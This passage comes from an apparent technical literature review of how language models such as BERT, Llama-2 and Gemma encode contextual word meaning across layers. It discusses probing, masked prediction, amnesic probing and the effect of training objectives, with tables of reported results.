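Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, propose a similar principle for language models in general. They placed 800 words in the same 128 sentence templates and measured how much each word's vector varied across the templates. To estimate how informative each word is, they asked models 150 questions about it and measured how far the answers were from the average over all words. Less informative words varied more with context. This agrees with Ethayarajh's finding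 that words such as "the" and "of" have some of the most variable vectors.

Cho and colleagues also measured the effect of one word on another at each layer. They ran a pair such as "Newton, he", stored the vector for "he" at one layer, inserted it into neutral questions about "he", and measured how much the answers changed. Nouns for people changed "who" more than "which", and other nouns did the reverse, so the effect depends on whether the words match as well as on how informative they are. Like changing the input, this test measures the total effect of context on the word up to that layer. The ten models include BERT-base and XLM-RoBERTa-large, but the main results come from Llama 3.2-1B, a left-to-right model.

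### How much the input embeddings already explain

Kim and colleagues' most surprising result concerns the source of the benefit. In a further comparison, they gave the model only the input embedding of the visible word, without the vectors stored from the full sentence. For many pairs of words, the model predicted the hidden word about as well as before. The 2022 preprint of *Reconstruction Probing* sets out the intermediate conditions in detail. Because log odds ratios add up, it is possible to divide the total benefit into three parts:

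$$\mathrm{LOR}(p_{\text{full}}, p_{\text{none}}) = \mathrm{LOR}(p_{\text{full}}, p_{\text{input}}) + \mathrm{LOR}(p_{\text{input}}, p_{\text{pos}}) + \mathrm{LOR}(p_{\text{pos}}, p_{\text{none}})$$

Here $p_{\text{none}}$ is the baseline, $p_{\text{pos}}$ adds only the positions, $p_{\text{input}}$ also reveals the context-free embedding of one word, and $p_{\text{full}}$ uses the vectors from the full sentence. In BERT, the total is roughly 7 to 10 units. Positions account for most of it, the word's embedding adds at most about 2.5 units, and the full-sentence vectors add only about 0.1 units. In RoBERTa and DistilBERT, the full-sentence vectors mostly make the predictions worse.

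The share attributed to positions is large partly because of the baseline. BERT always received position vectors during training, so removing them produces an input unlike any it was trained on. This share may mainly measure how badly BERT predicts words without position vectors.

The small share for the stored vectors reflects only how much more "account" helps predict "bank" when its vectors already contain information from the original sentence. It doesn't measure the total contribution of BERT's layers, because all 12 layers still process "account" and use it to predict "bank" when BERT receives only its input embedding. The stored vectors often add little because the word alone is a strong clue. The stored vectors were most often harmful for common pairs such as "United" and "States", where either word is enough to predict the other.

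The stored vectors helped BERT most where the visible word was ambiguous. Of the 100 cases in which Kim and colleagues found the largest benefit, 52 involved predicting the apostrophe in a contraction from a fragment such as "m" or "t". The letter "t" is ambiguous on its own, but its vector from "wasn't" indicates that it belongs to a contraction. Distinguishing the senses of a word like "bank" is a larger-scale version of the same task.

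The transplant itself may also hide some of the benefit. In ordinary use, the vector for "account" changes with the words around it at each layer. In the experiment, it stays fixed in a sentence of mask markers, a combination that never occurs in training. Kim and colleagues suggest masking only the word to be predicted, which would be closer to how BERT was trained. The preprint firmly rejected the idea that contextualization harms models, but the published version only advises caution.

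Klafka and Ettinger's experiment is better suited to isolating what the layers add. In their sentences, the input embeddings of the other words don't help identify a neighbour's number or animacy, yet BERT's final vectors still encode both. Natural sentences contain many pairs like "bank" and "account" that predict each other without any contextualization, so an average over such sentences is weak evidence about the cases where the layers are needed. These include most of the cases that matter for word sense, since "bank" has the same input embedding whether it means a lender or a riverside.

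Neither experiment shows that the upper layers add contextual information, because a final vector may contain information that arrived at layer 1. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) also suggests that a word's original identity can still be useful in upper layers, even after many rounds of contextualization. It describes a 12-layer model in which some layers take their attention values directly from the original token embeddings. This substitution improved the model in the deep layers but not in the shallow ones. The model was trained with the change in place, so the result does not show how BERT uses its own upper layers.

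## Hiding the target word so that only context supplies its meaning

Most of the experiments so far left the target word in the input. The word's own identity therefore affects both probe scores and similarities between vectors, whatever the context contributes. Replacing the target with a marker removes this confound. Ignoring normalization, the target's vector at layer $l$ is its input embedding plus the updates from each layer:

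$$h_l = e + p + \sum_{k=1}^{l} G_k(H_{k-1})$$

Here $e$ is the vector for the word piece, $p$ covers its position and text segment, and $G_k$ is the update at layer $k$. If every target is a mask marker, $e$ is always the same, so two targets in the same position start out identical and any later difference between them must come from context. The neighbours cannot pass back any trace of the word, because it appears nowhere in the sentence.

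Masking doesn't control for position, which can still differ between targets. It also changes what the vector represents. If "bank" is masked in "I accessed the bank account", the hidden word could also be "email" or "savings", so the vector represents what the context implies about the missing word, not how "bank" takes on one of its senses.

Masking the target word can reverse a trend across layers. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) measured how many classes a linear classifier could separate per dimension of BERT's vectors. Classes based on words, parts of speech, semantic tags and entity types all became easier to separate with depth when the target was masked, but harder when it was visible. The decline was largest for classes based on words, which were easiest to separate in the input embeddings. A decline across layers in an experiment with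 visible words may therefore occur because the vectors retain less information about the input word, not because they lose contextual information.

### Reading a prediction from every layer

In *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, Aoyama and Schneider (2022) looked for the order that probing studies had reported, but did so without training a probe. They took a collection of English web reviews and masked its 55,590 tokens one at a time. For each masked token, they fed its vector from the input embeddings and from each of BERT-base's 12 layers directly into BERT's own output classifier. They checked whether the top prediction was the original word and whether it had the same part of speech, using a set of 17 tags.

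Part-of-speech matches rose quickly in the lower layers and levelled off around the middle. Word matches rose almost steadily up to the top layer. Predictions with the right part of speech but the wrong word were most common around layers 5 and 6.

Aoyama and Schneider summarised the gains using Tenney and colleagues' "expected layer" measure, which would be 6.5 if all 12 layers contributed equally. The expected layer was 3.68 for part-of-speech matches and 5.22 for word matches, but it varied widely between kinds of words.

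| Original word | Expected layer, part of speech | Expected layer, word |
|---|---|---|
| Particle (such as "to" before a verb) | 1.80 | 2.08 |
| Determiner | 2.16 | 3.11 |
| Preposition | 3.16 | 5.01 |
| Adjective | 4.04 | 6.45 |
| Verb | 3.96 | 6.73 |
| Pronoun | 3.91 | 6.76 |
| Noun | 3.98 | 7.53 |
| Proper noun | 6.68 | 8.05 |

They suggest that words from large classes, such as nouns, need more layers because more candidates could fill the gap. Results for words inside fixed expressions, which should have fewer candidates, support this only loosely. For these words, the expected layer for word matches was lower in 10 of 14 categories, but the expected layer for part-of-speech matches was higher in 9.

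Aoyama and Schneider conclude that they have replicated the order found by probing, with syntax mostly in the lower layers and semantics spread across all of them. Part-of-speech prediction clearly levels off before exact-word prediction, but treating the two as syntax and semantics is less convincing. Part of speech may level off earlier because it is easier to predict, with only 17 possible tags compared with about 30,000 word pieces. Predicting the exact word also doesn't depend only on meaning, since grammar alone often determines a missing "the" or "to".

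Their examples give more evidence about contextual meaning. In a sentence about a company that fixed "my garage doors", they masked "garage". The top predictions at layer 3 included general adjectives such as "own", "new" and "old", along with "prison" and "hospital". Layer 6 added "bedroom" and "parking", and layer 12 ranked "car" and "garage" highest. The lower layers therefore contain information about doors, and the predictions become more specific to this kind of door in higher layers. When "us" was masked in "made us feel secure in our decision", layer 6 already predicted mostly pronouns, but "us" did not rank first until layer 11, even though "our" is nearby.

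Low accuracy in the lower layers is hard to interpret because, as Aoyama and Schneider acknowledge, BERT was not trained to make predictions from them. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) tested how much this matters in a 24-layer BERT. It fitted a matrix $A$ that converts a masked word's vector at layer $\ell$ into an estimate of its vector at the top layer $L$:

$$\min_A \sum_s \lVert A h_s^{\ell} - h_s^{L} \rVert^2$$

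The sum is over 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. The test then measured how often an early layer's top prediction was among the final layer's leading predictions. For the first ten layers, feeding the vectors directly into the output classifier gave scores near zero. Converting them first gave scores of 8% to 52%, depending on the layer and on how many of the final layer's predictions counted as leading.

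For the masked word after "aldridge had shoulder surgery in", reading the vector directly at layer 12 of 24 gave "cyclist", "emergencies" and "seniors". After conversion, the same vector gave "2009", "2008" and "2010", close to the final layer's "september" and "november". The vector already indicated that a date was missing, but in a form the output classifier could not use. Aoyama and Schneider's curves therefore probably place some information at too high a layer. The conversion does reintroduce trained parameters, but it is trained to imitate BERT's top layer and uses no linguistic labels.

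### The largest differences between masked positions

Both kinds of reading start with a chosen target, such as a word or a tag. Schuster and Hegelich (2022), in *From BERT's Point of View*, instead looked for the largest differences among masked tokens and then asked what explained them. They clustered the tokens' vectors and extracted the principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then trained small networks to predict these from the context's words without their order, from its part-of-speech tags in order, or from the token's position alone.

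The table shows how much of the variation in BERT-base's first principal component each kind of information explained on test data. Each pair of figures is for layer 6 and layer 12.

| Masked tokens | Context words | Part-of-speech order | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns meaning "person", "manner" or "line" | .86, .88 | .95, .93 | .18, .17 |
| "Person" and names of people | .15, .54 | .88, .66 | .48, .29 |
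| Random words in climate tweets | .10, .13 | .68, .35 | .35, .23 |
| A climate activist's name in tweets | .58, .45 | .88, .44 | .60, .18 |

At layer 6, part-of-speech order explains most of the main difference in every dataset. In three of the four, position alone explains about half as much or more. These shares overlap because part-of-speech order also indicates position. One cluster of masked references to people consisted entirely of tokens followed by an apostrophe. In the tweets, layer 12 separated tokens at the end of a sentence from the rest. Position and grammar can thus dominate the geometry even when all the masked tokens refer to the same person.

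Between layers 6 and 12, the share explained by grammar falls in all four datasets, while the share explained by context words rises in three. In DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, the grammar share falls and the context-word share rises in all four. This fits the view that the upper layers encode relatively more about meaning, as far as a list of context words can measure it. But a principal component captures only the largest source of variation, so a sense distinction could be perfectly readable from a layer and still have little effect on its clusters.

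### Phrases such as "layer su layer"

Some phrases have a meaning that none of their words has alone. "Day to day" suggests succession, while "face to face" suggests two things opposite each other, although both have the same form and preposition. In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) trained linear probes on each BERT-base layer's vector for "to" in such phrases. No noun appeared in both training and test phrases.

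One probe distinguished these phrases from lookalikes such as "sticking plastic to plastic" with more than 90% accuracy by layer 5, compared with about 68% for a probe on context-free GloVe vectors for the noun. Another classified phrases as succession, juxtaposition or lookalike. It correctly identified nearly 80% of the examples in each class and did well even in the early layers, while the GloVe probe averaged about 54%.

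Scivetti and Schneider then tested the first probe on scrambled phrases without retraining it. In layers 1–3, the probe often accepted "go to room room" in place of "go room to room". It rejected scrambled phrases best at layer 9. The early layers may therefore have enough information to identify the phrase from its words, but not to check that the words are in the right order.

Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026), in *'Layer su Layer'*, extended this work to Italian and added a version with the preposition hidden. They used 1,281 phrases with the preposition "a" ("to") or "su" ("on"), such as "layer su layer" ("layer upon layer"), and 989 distractors. They ran an Italian BERT, multilingual BERT, the Italian model UmBERTo and XLM-RoBERTa. To hide the preposition, they replaced it with a marker that normally stands for unknown words. At each layer, they trained one probe on the preposition's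 vector and another on the marker's vector. The nouns stayed visible, so this hides less than masking a content word does.

Both probes identified the phrases with high accuracy, though they beat a baseline of context-free fastText vectors only in the middle to late layers. They also beat this baseline when classifying phrases as succession, accumulation or juxtaposition, but they beat fastText vectors for the inflected noun only in the highest layers. The inflected form is a strong clue because phrases with "su" mean succession when the noun is singular and accumulation when it is plural. The probes were less accurate on phrases with "a", which can indicate succession or juxtaposition. For example, they classified "porta a porta" ("door to door") as juxtaposition when it described a salesman.

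In the most informative test, Gorzoni and colleagues trained the probes on phrases with "a" and "su" and tested them on 100 phrases with "per" ("by") and "dopo" ("after"), all of which express succession. With the preposition hidden, accuracy was moderate in the earliest layers and rose steadily to nearly 90% in the final ones. With the preposition visible, accuracy started near the baseline, rose sharply in layers 4–8 and reached a similar level in the late layers.

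When the preposition is hidden, usable contextual information appears before layers 4–8 and scores rise gradually. This casts doubt on the conclusion, suggested by the visible-preposition curve alone, that the models compute the phrase's meaning in those layers. A likely explanation for the sharp rise when the preposition is visible is that unfamiliar prepositions interfere with the probe until their identity has faded enough from the vector. The English experiment largely avoids this problem without hiding anything, because every phrase contains "to" and the preposition's identity therefore cannot distinguish the classes. This may help explain the good scores in early layers.

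However, all 100 test phrases have the same correct answer, so a probe biased towards "succession" on unfamiliar phrases would also score well. Adding phrases with "contro" ("against"), which express juxtaposition, would reveal this bias.

### Clause patterns in the middle layers

*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (Liu and Wu, February 2026) points to lower layers than the Italian results do. Liu and Wu examined four clause patterns that contribute meaning of their own, such as "She painted the wall red" and "He fought his way to the top". They took 200 examples of each from fiction and left all the words visible. For each sentence, they recorded the vector of the special marker that BERT places at the start. These vectors clustered most distinctly by pattern at layer 4, and Liu and Wu describe layers 3–7 as specialising in these clusters.

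The start marker has the same embedding and position in every sentence, so differences between its vectors must come from the rest of the sentence, as with a masked word. But the sentences differ in vocabulary as well as pattern. The "way" pattern formed the tightest cluster, and all its examples contain the word "way".

Differences in measurement also partly explain the disagreement with Gorzoni and colleagues. Liu and Wu's linear probes identified the pattern with over 90% accuracy from layer 2 to layer 12, so the information remains readable after the clusters become less distinct. Their result for layer 1 is harder to accept. They report accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing for every word they probed, including the object, but a probe that recognised "way" as the object and guessed among the other three patterns would score 50%.

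### Removing a property and testing the prediction

None of these probes can show whether BERT relies on what they find. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. When a linear probe for the property uses a single direction $w$, the projection that removes it turns a vector $h$ into

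$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If nouns and verbs differed only along $w = (1, 0)$, removing that direction would change the vector $(3, 2)$ to $(0, 2)$, and a linear classifier could no longer tell nouns from verbs. Elazar and colleagues repeated this removal with new probes and, as a control, removed the same number of random directions.

The table gives results, in percent, for masked words at BERT-base's last layer. The last three columns show how often BERT predicted the original word.

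| Property | Probe accuracy | Before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of named entity | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |

A probe can detect the start of a phrase about as well as the part of speech, but removing information about phrase starts hardly affects prediction. The result for dependencies is uninformative because the procedure removed so many directions that removing as many at random did equal damage.

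Removing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy far more on some words than on others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. After the removal, BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and".

Elazar and colleagues then removed each property from one layer at a time and ran the remaining layers. With the target masked, removing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only near the top layers. Removing entity type did the most damage at layer 4, and removing phrase boundaries did the most at layers 5–7. With the target visible, removing part of speech or entity type did the most damage at layer 11, where accuracy fell 41 and 31 points below the random control, respectively.

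These results agree only partly with the pipeline order, which places part of speech early and entity types later. They also depend on whether the word is visible. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it if the word was visible, presumably because the word itself indicates its part of speech. When the word was masked and they removed this information at layer 2, later probes scored only 33% to 42%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. BERT seems to depend on early contextual information about a masked word's part of speech, which it cannot easily rebuild later.

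The size of these effects is less certain, because the removal method can damage other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the last-layer test with two more precise methods. These removed broad part of speech by taking out 12 directions, compared with 240 for the original method. Accuracy on masked words fell from 57.0% to 48.6% with one method and 50.4% with the other, compared with 33.3% with the original. Removing 12 random directions had almost no effect, so BERT uses part of speech here, but much less than the original experiment suggested.

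*LEACE* (2023), which introduced one of the more precise methods, repeated the layer-by-layer test with visible words. Removing part of speech had little effect before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, as Elazar and colleagues had found. But when *LEACE* used Elazar and colleagues' original method, the largest effect came at layer 6. The layer that appears most important can therefore depend on how the experimenter removes the property. Neither follow-up repeated the layer-by-layer test with masked words, so the evidence for layers 3 and 4 still comes from the less precise method.

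Entity type is the closest of these properties to contextual meaning, since only the context can show whether a masked word names a person or a company. Removing entity-type information at the last layer lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, compared with 0.8 for random removal, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information to predict words. But the difference between entity types is much broader than the difference between two senses of "bank".

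## How the training objective shapes what later layers hold

BERT's upper layers have to predict the word at each position, which may be why information about meaning is often easiest to find there. A left-to-right model has to predict the next word instead, so its upper layers have less need to retain the current word's meaning. Researchers have tested this explanation by training one architecture on different objectives and by running the same tests on different kinds of model. The main rival explanation is that semantic tasks are harder than syntactic ones and take more layers in any network.

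### What "more information" can mean

BERT computes every vector from its input, and computation can lose information but not create it. This is the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let $S$ be a sentence, $R_l$ the full set of vectors at layer $l$, and $T$ a property such as the sense of "bank". The mutual information $I(T;S)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $S$ reduces the uncertainty about $T$. The inequality gives

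$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;R_1) \ge I(T;R_2) \ge \dots \ge I(T;R_{12})$$

So the vectors at layer 12, taken together, cannot contain more information about meaning than the sentence or the vectors at layer 1 do.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence. They assume that BERT never gives the same vector to words in two different sentences. If so, a function could recover the sentence from the vectors. Since computing a function cannot add information, the vectors must already contain everything in the sentence. The researchers call the assumption mild because there are far more possible vectors than sentences.

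*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar property for left-to-right models. Two different inputs almost surely give different vectors at the last position, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. The proof treats the distance between the two vectors as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights, and one hand-built example rules out the first case. The paper also reports billions of comparisons in six models, none of which found two inputs with the same vector. The theorem does not cover BERT, whose attention runs in both directions.

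If the assumption holds for BERT, the layer 1 vector for "bank" in principle identifies the whole sentence, because it already depends on every word, and no later layer can add anything. In practice, much of that information lies in differences too small for a probe, or the next layer, to use. A later layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the sentence than an earlier one. When a study finds "more semantic information" at layer 9 than at layer 3, the word's vector may have gained a detectable amount of information about its neighbours, or a property may have become easier to read.

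Pimentel and colleagues' own results show how much the ease of extracting information from vectors matters. In six of eleven languages, their part-of-speech probes did slightly worse with multilingual BERT's vectors than with context-free fastText vectors, which could not happen with perfect probes. They conclude that researchers should rigorously define ease of extraction, but do not offer a definition.

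### One architecture, three objectives

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) give the most direct evidence on the effect of training objectives. They trained the same six-layer network separately on masked prediction, left-to-right prediction and translation, using the same training text and initial weights. Their findings held when they repeated the experiment with different initial weights, two language pairs and between 2.5 and 38 million sentence pairs.

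To estimate how much a word's vector reveals about the word, they collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent word pieces. At each layer they sorted the vectors into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between the word $x$ and the cluster $c$:

$$I(X;C) = \sum_{x,c} p(x,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,c)}{p(x)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose the only words were "is" and "was", equally common. If every cluster contained only one of them, the cluster would provide 1 bit of information. If every cluster were a 90–10 mixture, it would provide about 0.53 bits, and an even mixture would provide none.

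| Objective | What the top vector has to predict | Information about the input word, from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | The next word | Falls |
| Translation | Nothing directly, since a second network reads all the vectors | Falls, but much less sharply |
| Masked | The original word at the same position | Falls, then recovers in the top two layers |

Voita and colleagues describe two phases in the masked model, context encoding followed by token reconstruction. During context encoding, a token's vector gains information about the surrounding words and loses some information about the token's own identity. During token reconstruction, the vector recovers that identity for the prediction.

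The top layers can recover information about a word's identity without violating the data-processing inequality, because the inequality applies to a whole layer, not to one word's vector. Voita and colleagues infer that the recovered information comes from other positions. But the clusters capture only the larger differences between vectors, so the word's identity may instead have survived in smaller differences that the top layers then enlarged.

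A second test shows that context supplies at least some of the information in later layers. When a word was replaced with a random one, deeper layers held less information about the random word and more about the original. Because the original word was not in the input, that information must have come from the surrounding words.

The training procedure encourages this inference even for words the model can see. Of the words selected for prediction but not masked, half are replaced with random words. Copying the input at these positions would be right only half the time, so the model has to check each word against its context.

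Voita and colleagues confirmed the two phases without estimating mutual information. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar input embeddings, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is". At each layer they counted how many of an occurrence's nearest neighbours were the same word. The resulting curves had almost the same shapes as the mutual information curves.

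In the masked model, the same method showed that the identity of the adjacent words mattered most at layer 2 and less in later layers. The word's CCG supertag, a detailed grammatical category that specifies what the word combines with on its left and right, also mattered less in the later layers. In the left-to-right model, later layers held less information about the preceding word and more about the following word.

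To measure how much each layer changes the vectors, they used a weighted form of canonical correlation analysis, the method Alleman and colleagues used to check their distortion results. In the translation model, each layer changed the vectors less than the one before. The other two models showed no steady decline, which is consistent with a second phase of heavy processing. When the masked model was rebuilding the words' identities, the vectors for rare words changed more than those for frequent words, presumably because a rare word is harder to specify. Changing the training objective also produced far larger differences between models than changing the initial weights did.

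Voita and colleagues found that rare words had an extreme influence on other words in the first layer of the translation model and at every layer of the left-to-right model, but not in the lower layers of the masked model. They suspected that masked training keeps a network from relying on any word before checking its context. To test this, they retrained the other two models with 10% of the input words replaced at random, and the extreme influence disappeared.

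### What the two phases predict for BERT

If BERT works the same way, information about syntax and neighbouring words should peak below the top layer, because the model needs it only as a means to the prediction. Information about the word's content should persist into higher layers, because the prediction itself requires it. This would explain why semantic properties often remain readable in higher layers than syntactic ones, and why the top layer is not always best, since the last layers turn a representation of the word in its context into a guess at the word.

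Several results in BERT fit the idea that the training objective shapes what later layers hold. Jawahar and colleagues' probes for tree depth and top constituents performed best in the middle layers, and Zhao and colleagues' semantic-class scores barely rose in the top two layers. When Aoyama and Schneider masked words, BERT's predictions of the exact word kept improving until almost the last layer.

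The predicted return of the input word's identity has much weaker support. Li and Subramani's probe for a word's dictionary form became less accurate all the way up BERT-base. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the share of similarity due to a shared word rose at layer 11 but fell to its lowest value at layer 12. Part of the reconstruction may happen after layer 12, because BERT's output classifier transforms the vector once more before comparing it with the vocabulary. It is also unclear how the phases of a six-layer network map onto twelve layers. Reconstruction should begin at layer 9 if it always takes a third of the layers, or at layer 11 if it always takes two.

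### The same meaning test on Llama-2 and BERT

Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, ran the same test of word meaning on BERT-large and Llama-2, a left-to-right model with 32 layers. Like Luo and colleagues, they used pairs from the Word-in-Context dataset and labelled a pair "same sense" when the cosine between the word's two vectors exceeded a threshold. They first standardised the vectors at each layer, then set the threshold on 638 pairs and tested it on 1,400 others.

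In Llama-2, the vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river" cannot depend on "river", because "river" comes later. Liu and colleagues therefore also entered each sentence twice in a row and used the vector for the second "bank", which can depend on the whole first copy. In a third version, they asked the model what the word means in the sentence and used the vector for the final colon, after which the model would begin its answer.

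| Model and vector | Best layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, the word | 22 of 24 | 71.0 |
| Llama-2, the word | 11 of 32 | 63.6 |
| Llama-2, the word in the second copy | 8 of 32 | 68.1 |
| Llama-2, the colon after the question | 21 of 32 | 72.7 |

Llama-2's accuracy with the target word's own vector rose in the lower layers and then declined, though it stayed above chance at the top. Liu and colleagues also tested the vector of the word just before the target in the second copy, from which the model predicts the target. Accuracy there rose with depth and became comparable to that of the target's own vector. Llama-2's upper layers therefore do contain information about the meaning of "bank", but at the position from which the model predicts the word. BERT predicts a word at the word's own position, so the information stays there.

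The exact peak in BERT-large is doubtful, because Luo and colleagues, using other pairs from the same dataset, found that layer 12 of 24 was best. That is still later than the other model's peak, which is a quarter or a third of the way up. The two models also differ in size, training text and date, so a comparison of this kind can't show that the training objective causes the whole difference.

In Ait Hou and Hwa's measurements, a shared word's contribution rises again near the top of ELECTRA but is lowest in GPT-2's final layer. The training objective may also explain this difference, since ELECTRA is trained to classify each visible word as genuine or not, while GPT-2 is trained to predict the next word.

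### Word senses in Gemma, and the dispute over middle layers

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern across layers in a newer left-to-right model. They trained linear probes on two versions of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to choose among the 1,000 most frequent word senses in SemCor. Accuracy fell in the middle layers and partly recovered in the upper half, but the later layers never did better than the early ones. The lack of improvement in the upper layers agrees with Liu and colleagues, but the recovery does not, since the simplest version of the explanation based on the training objective predicts a continued decline.

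The probe may be measuring word identity rather than sense. Most sense labels apply to only a few words each, so predicting the right label requires information about which word is present. In the same study, a separate probe for the identity of the input word also did best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then improved somewhat before declining again near the end. The dip in sense accuracy could simply result from the dip in word identity information. Scoring each word only against its own senses would remove this problem.

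Rizwan and colleagues also disagree with *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) about the middle layers. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that use one vector for a whole text, such as classifying or grouping documents. The best layer was often near the middle and beat the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. This was true of BERT as well as left-to-right models, so masked training does not make the last layer best for every semantic purpose.

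To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measured how compressed the vectors of a text are at each layer. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the words' vectors, the entropy is

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Two vectors of equal length have an entropy of 0 if they point the same way and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if they are at right angles. Entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, a left-to-right model, but stayed high throughout BERT. Image models provide a partial test of the cause. Four that do not predict an image piece by piece, including two trained to fill in hidden patches, became steadily more accurate towards the last layers. The one that predicts pieces in order had an entropy dip and its best accuracy in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that sequential prediction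 causes the drop in entropy, although a single image model is weak evidence for this.

Rizwan and colleagues found weak semantic performance at 40–60% of the model's depth, where entropy was lowest and beginning to rise again. In one test, the model had to place a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a different sentence with many of the same words, and only the later layers did this more reliably. They found a similar dip in a Gemma-based embedding model with bidirectional attention, even though its entropy was nearly constant, so compression alone cannot be the cause. The two studies used different models and tasks, but both found that the last layer is seldom the best. This is weak evidence about word sense because both studies mostly compare whole texts.

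*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) compared how representations change across the layers of 31 models, rather than what they contain. It summarised each layer by its main directions of variation and located the sharpest turn in the path from layer to layer. On average, the turn came at 56% of the depth in embedding models built on bidirectional networks, 89% in those built on left-to-right networks, and 78% in ordinary left-to-right models. A late switch to predicting the next word would produce a late turn. The bidirectional models in the sample had further training to compare texts and no longer predict words, so their earlier turn is not evidence about BERT's reconstruction phase.

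### When left-to-right models stop reading their context

Left-to-right models also seem to take in information about other words in a distinct phase. Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, altered the vectors of all the earlier words at one layer and let the model continue from there. In one version they replaced the vectors with random ones of the same length, and in another they froze them, so that every later layer had to use the same copy.

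Three 32-layer models answered 194 questions about capital cities as accurately as usual when the experimenters froze the vectors for earlier words in roughly the top half of the layers, or replaced them with noise in roughly the top 30%. The same changes in lower layers reduced accuracy almost to chance. In a third test, the experimenters replaced the vector for "Italy" with the vector for "France" from another question. The models answered "Paris" if the swap came early enough, but still answered "Rome" if it came in the top third of the layers.

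By that stage, the last position had evidently already collected the information needed for prediction. Ben Artzy and Schwartz describe two phases, one that gathers information from earlier words and one that processes it internally. These closely resemble the first two phases of Voita and colleagues' masked model, so gathering context first and predicting later may be common to both objectives. The objectives differ in which word the model has to predict in the second phase.

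The boundary varies, however. On a reading-comprehension test, Mistral-7B matched its normal accuracy only when the freeze began at layer 30 of 32. On simple sums, a model specialised in mathematics tolerated noise only in the top 10% of layers, and it failed completely if the experimenters switched off attention from any layer onwards. The experiments measure whether the answer depends on the earlier words' vectors, not what those vectors contain.

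### Changing the objective of BERT itself

Other evidence suggests that the objective matters less than Voita and colleagues' results imply. Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, trained BERT-base from scratch on five objectives and tested each model on nine of the ten sentence tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used. Three of the objectives have little to do with language: predicting the first character of a masked word, the remainder when the sum of its character codes is divided by 5, or a class chosen at random. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each model's best layer on four of the tasks.

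| Training objective | Top constituents | Tense | Subject number | Odd man out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the masked word | 76.9 | 88.5 | 87.4 | 61.7 |
| Detect shuffled and random words | 83.6 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| Predict the first character | 81.1 | 86.0 | 88.9 | 56.5 |
| Predict the character-code remainder | 81.4 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 54.0 |
| Predict a random class | 71.4 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 50.4 |

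Apart from the random objective, the differences are mostly small, and masked-word prediction is the worst of the other four at identifying top constituents. The paper's text gives its score as 83.6%, but that is the detection objective's score. Alajrami and Aletras suspect that training data and model size matter more than the objective, and that all the models mainly learn which words occur together.

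The odd-man-out task is an exception that Alajrami and Aletras do not discuss. It requires noticing that a noun or verb does not fit its sentence, so it comes closest of these tasks to testing contextual meaning. Scores on it fall steadily down the table, from 61.7% to chance, and the five objectives rank in the same order in the two smaller BERTs they also trained. Masked-word prediction even beats the objective that trains a model to detect misplaced words. The small differences on the other tasks may mean that those tasks need little more than what almost any training preserves. For example, the medium-sized BERT trained on random classes scored 86.1% on tense, while the one trained on masked words scored 85.9%.

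These scores also come from each model's best layer, wherever it is, so they do not test the part of the explanation about later layers, namely that an objective moves information up or down the stack.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) compared layers of ModernBERT, a recent masked model, in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*. They adapted the model to medical text, training some copies on masked prediction throughout and switching others to left-to-right prediction before returning them to masked prediction for a tenth as long. In the 22-layer French version, this detour raised the average score on eight medical tasks by 2.8 points.

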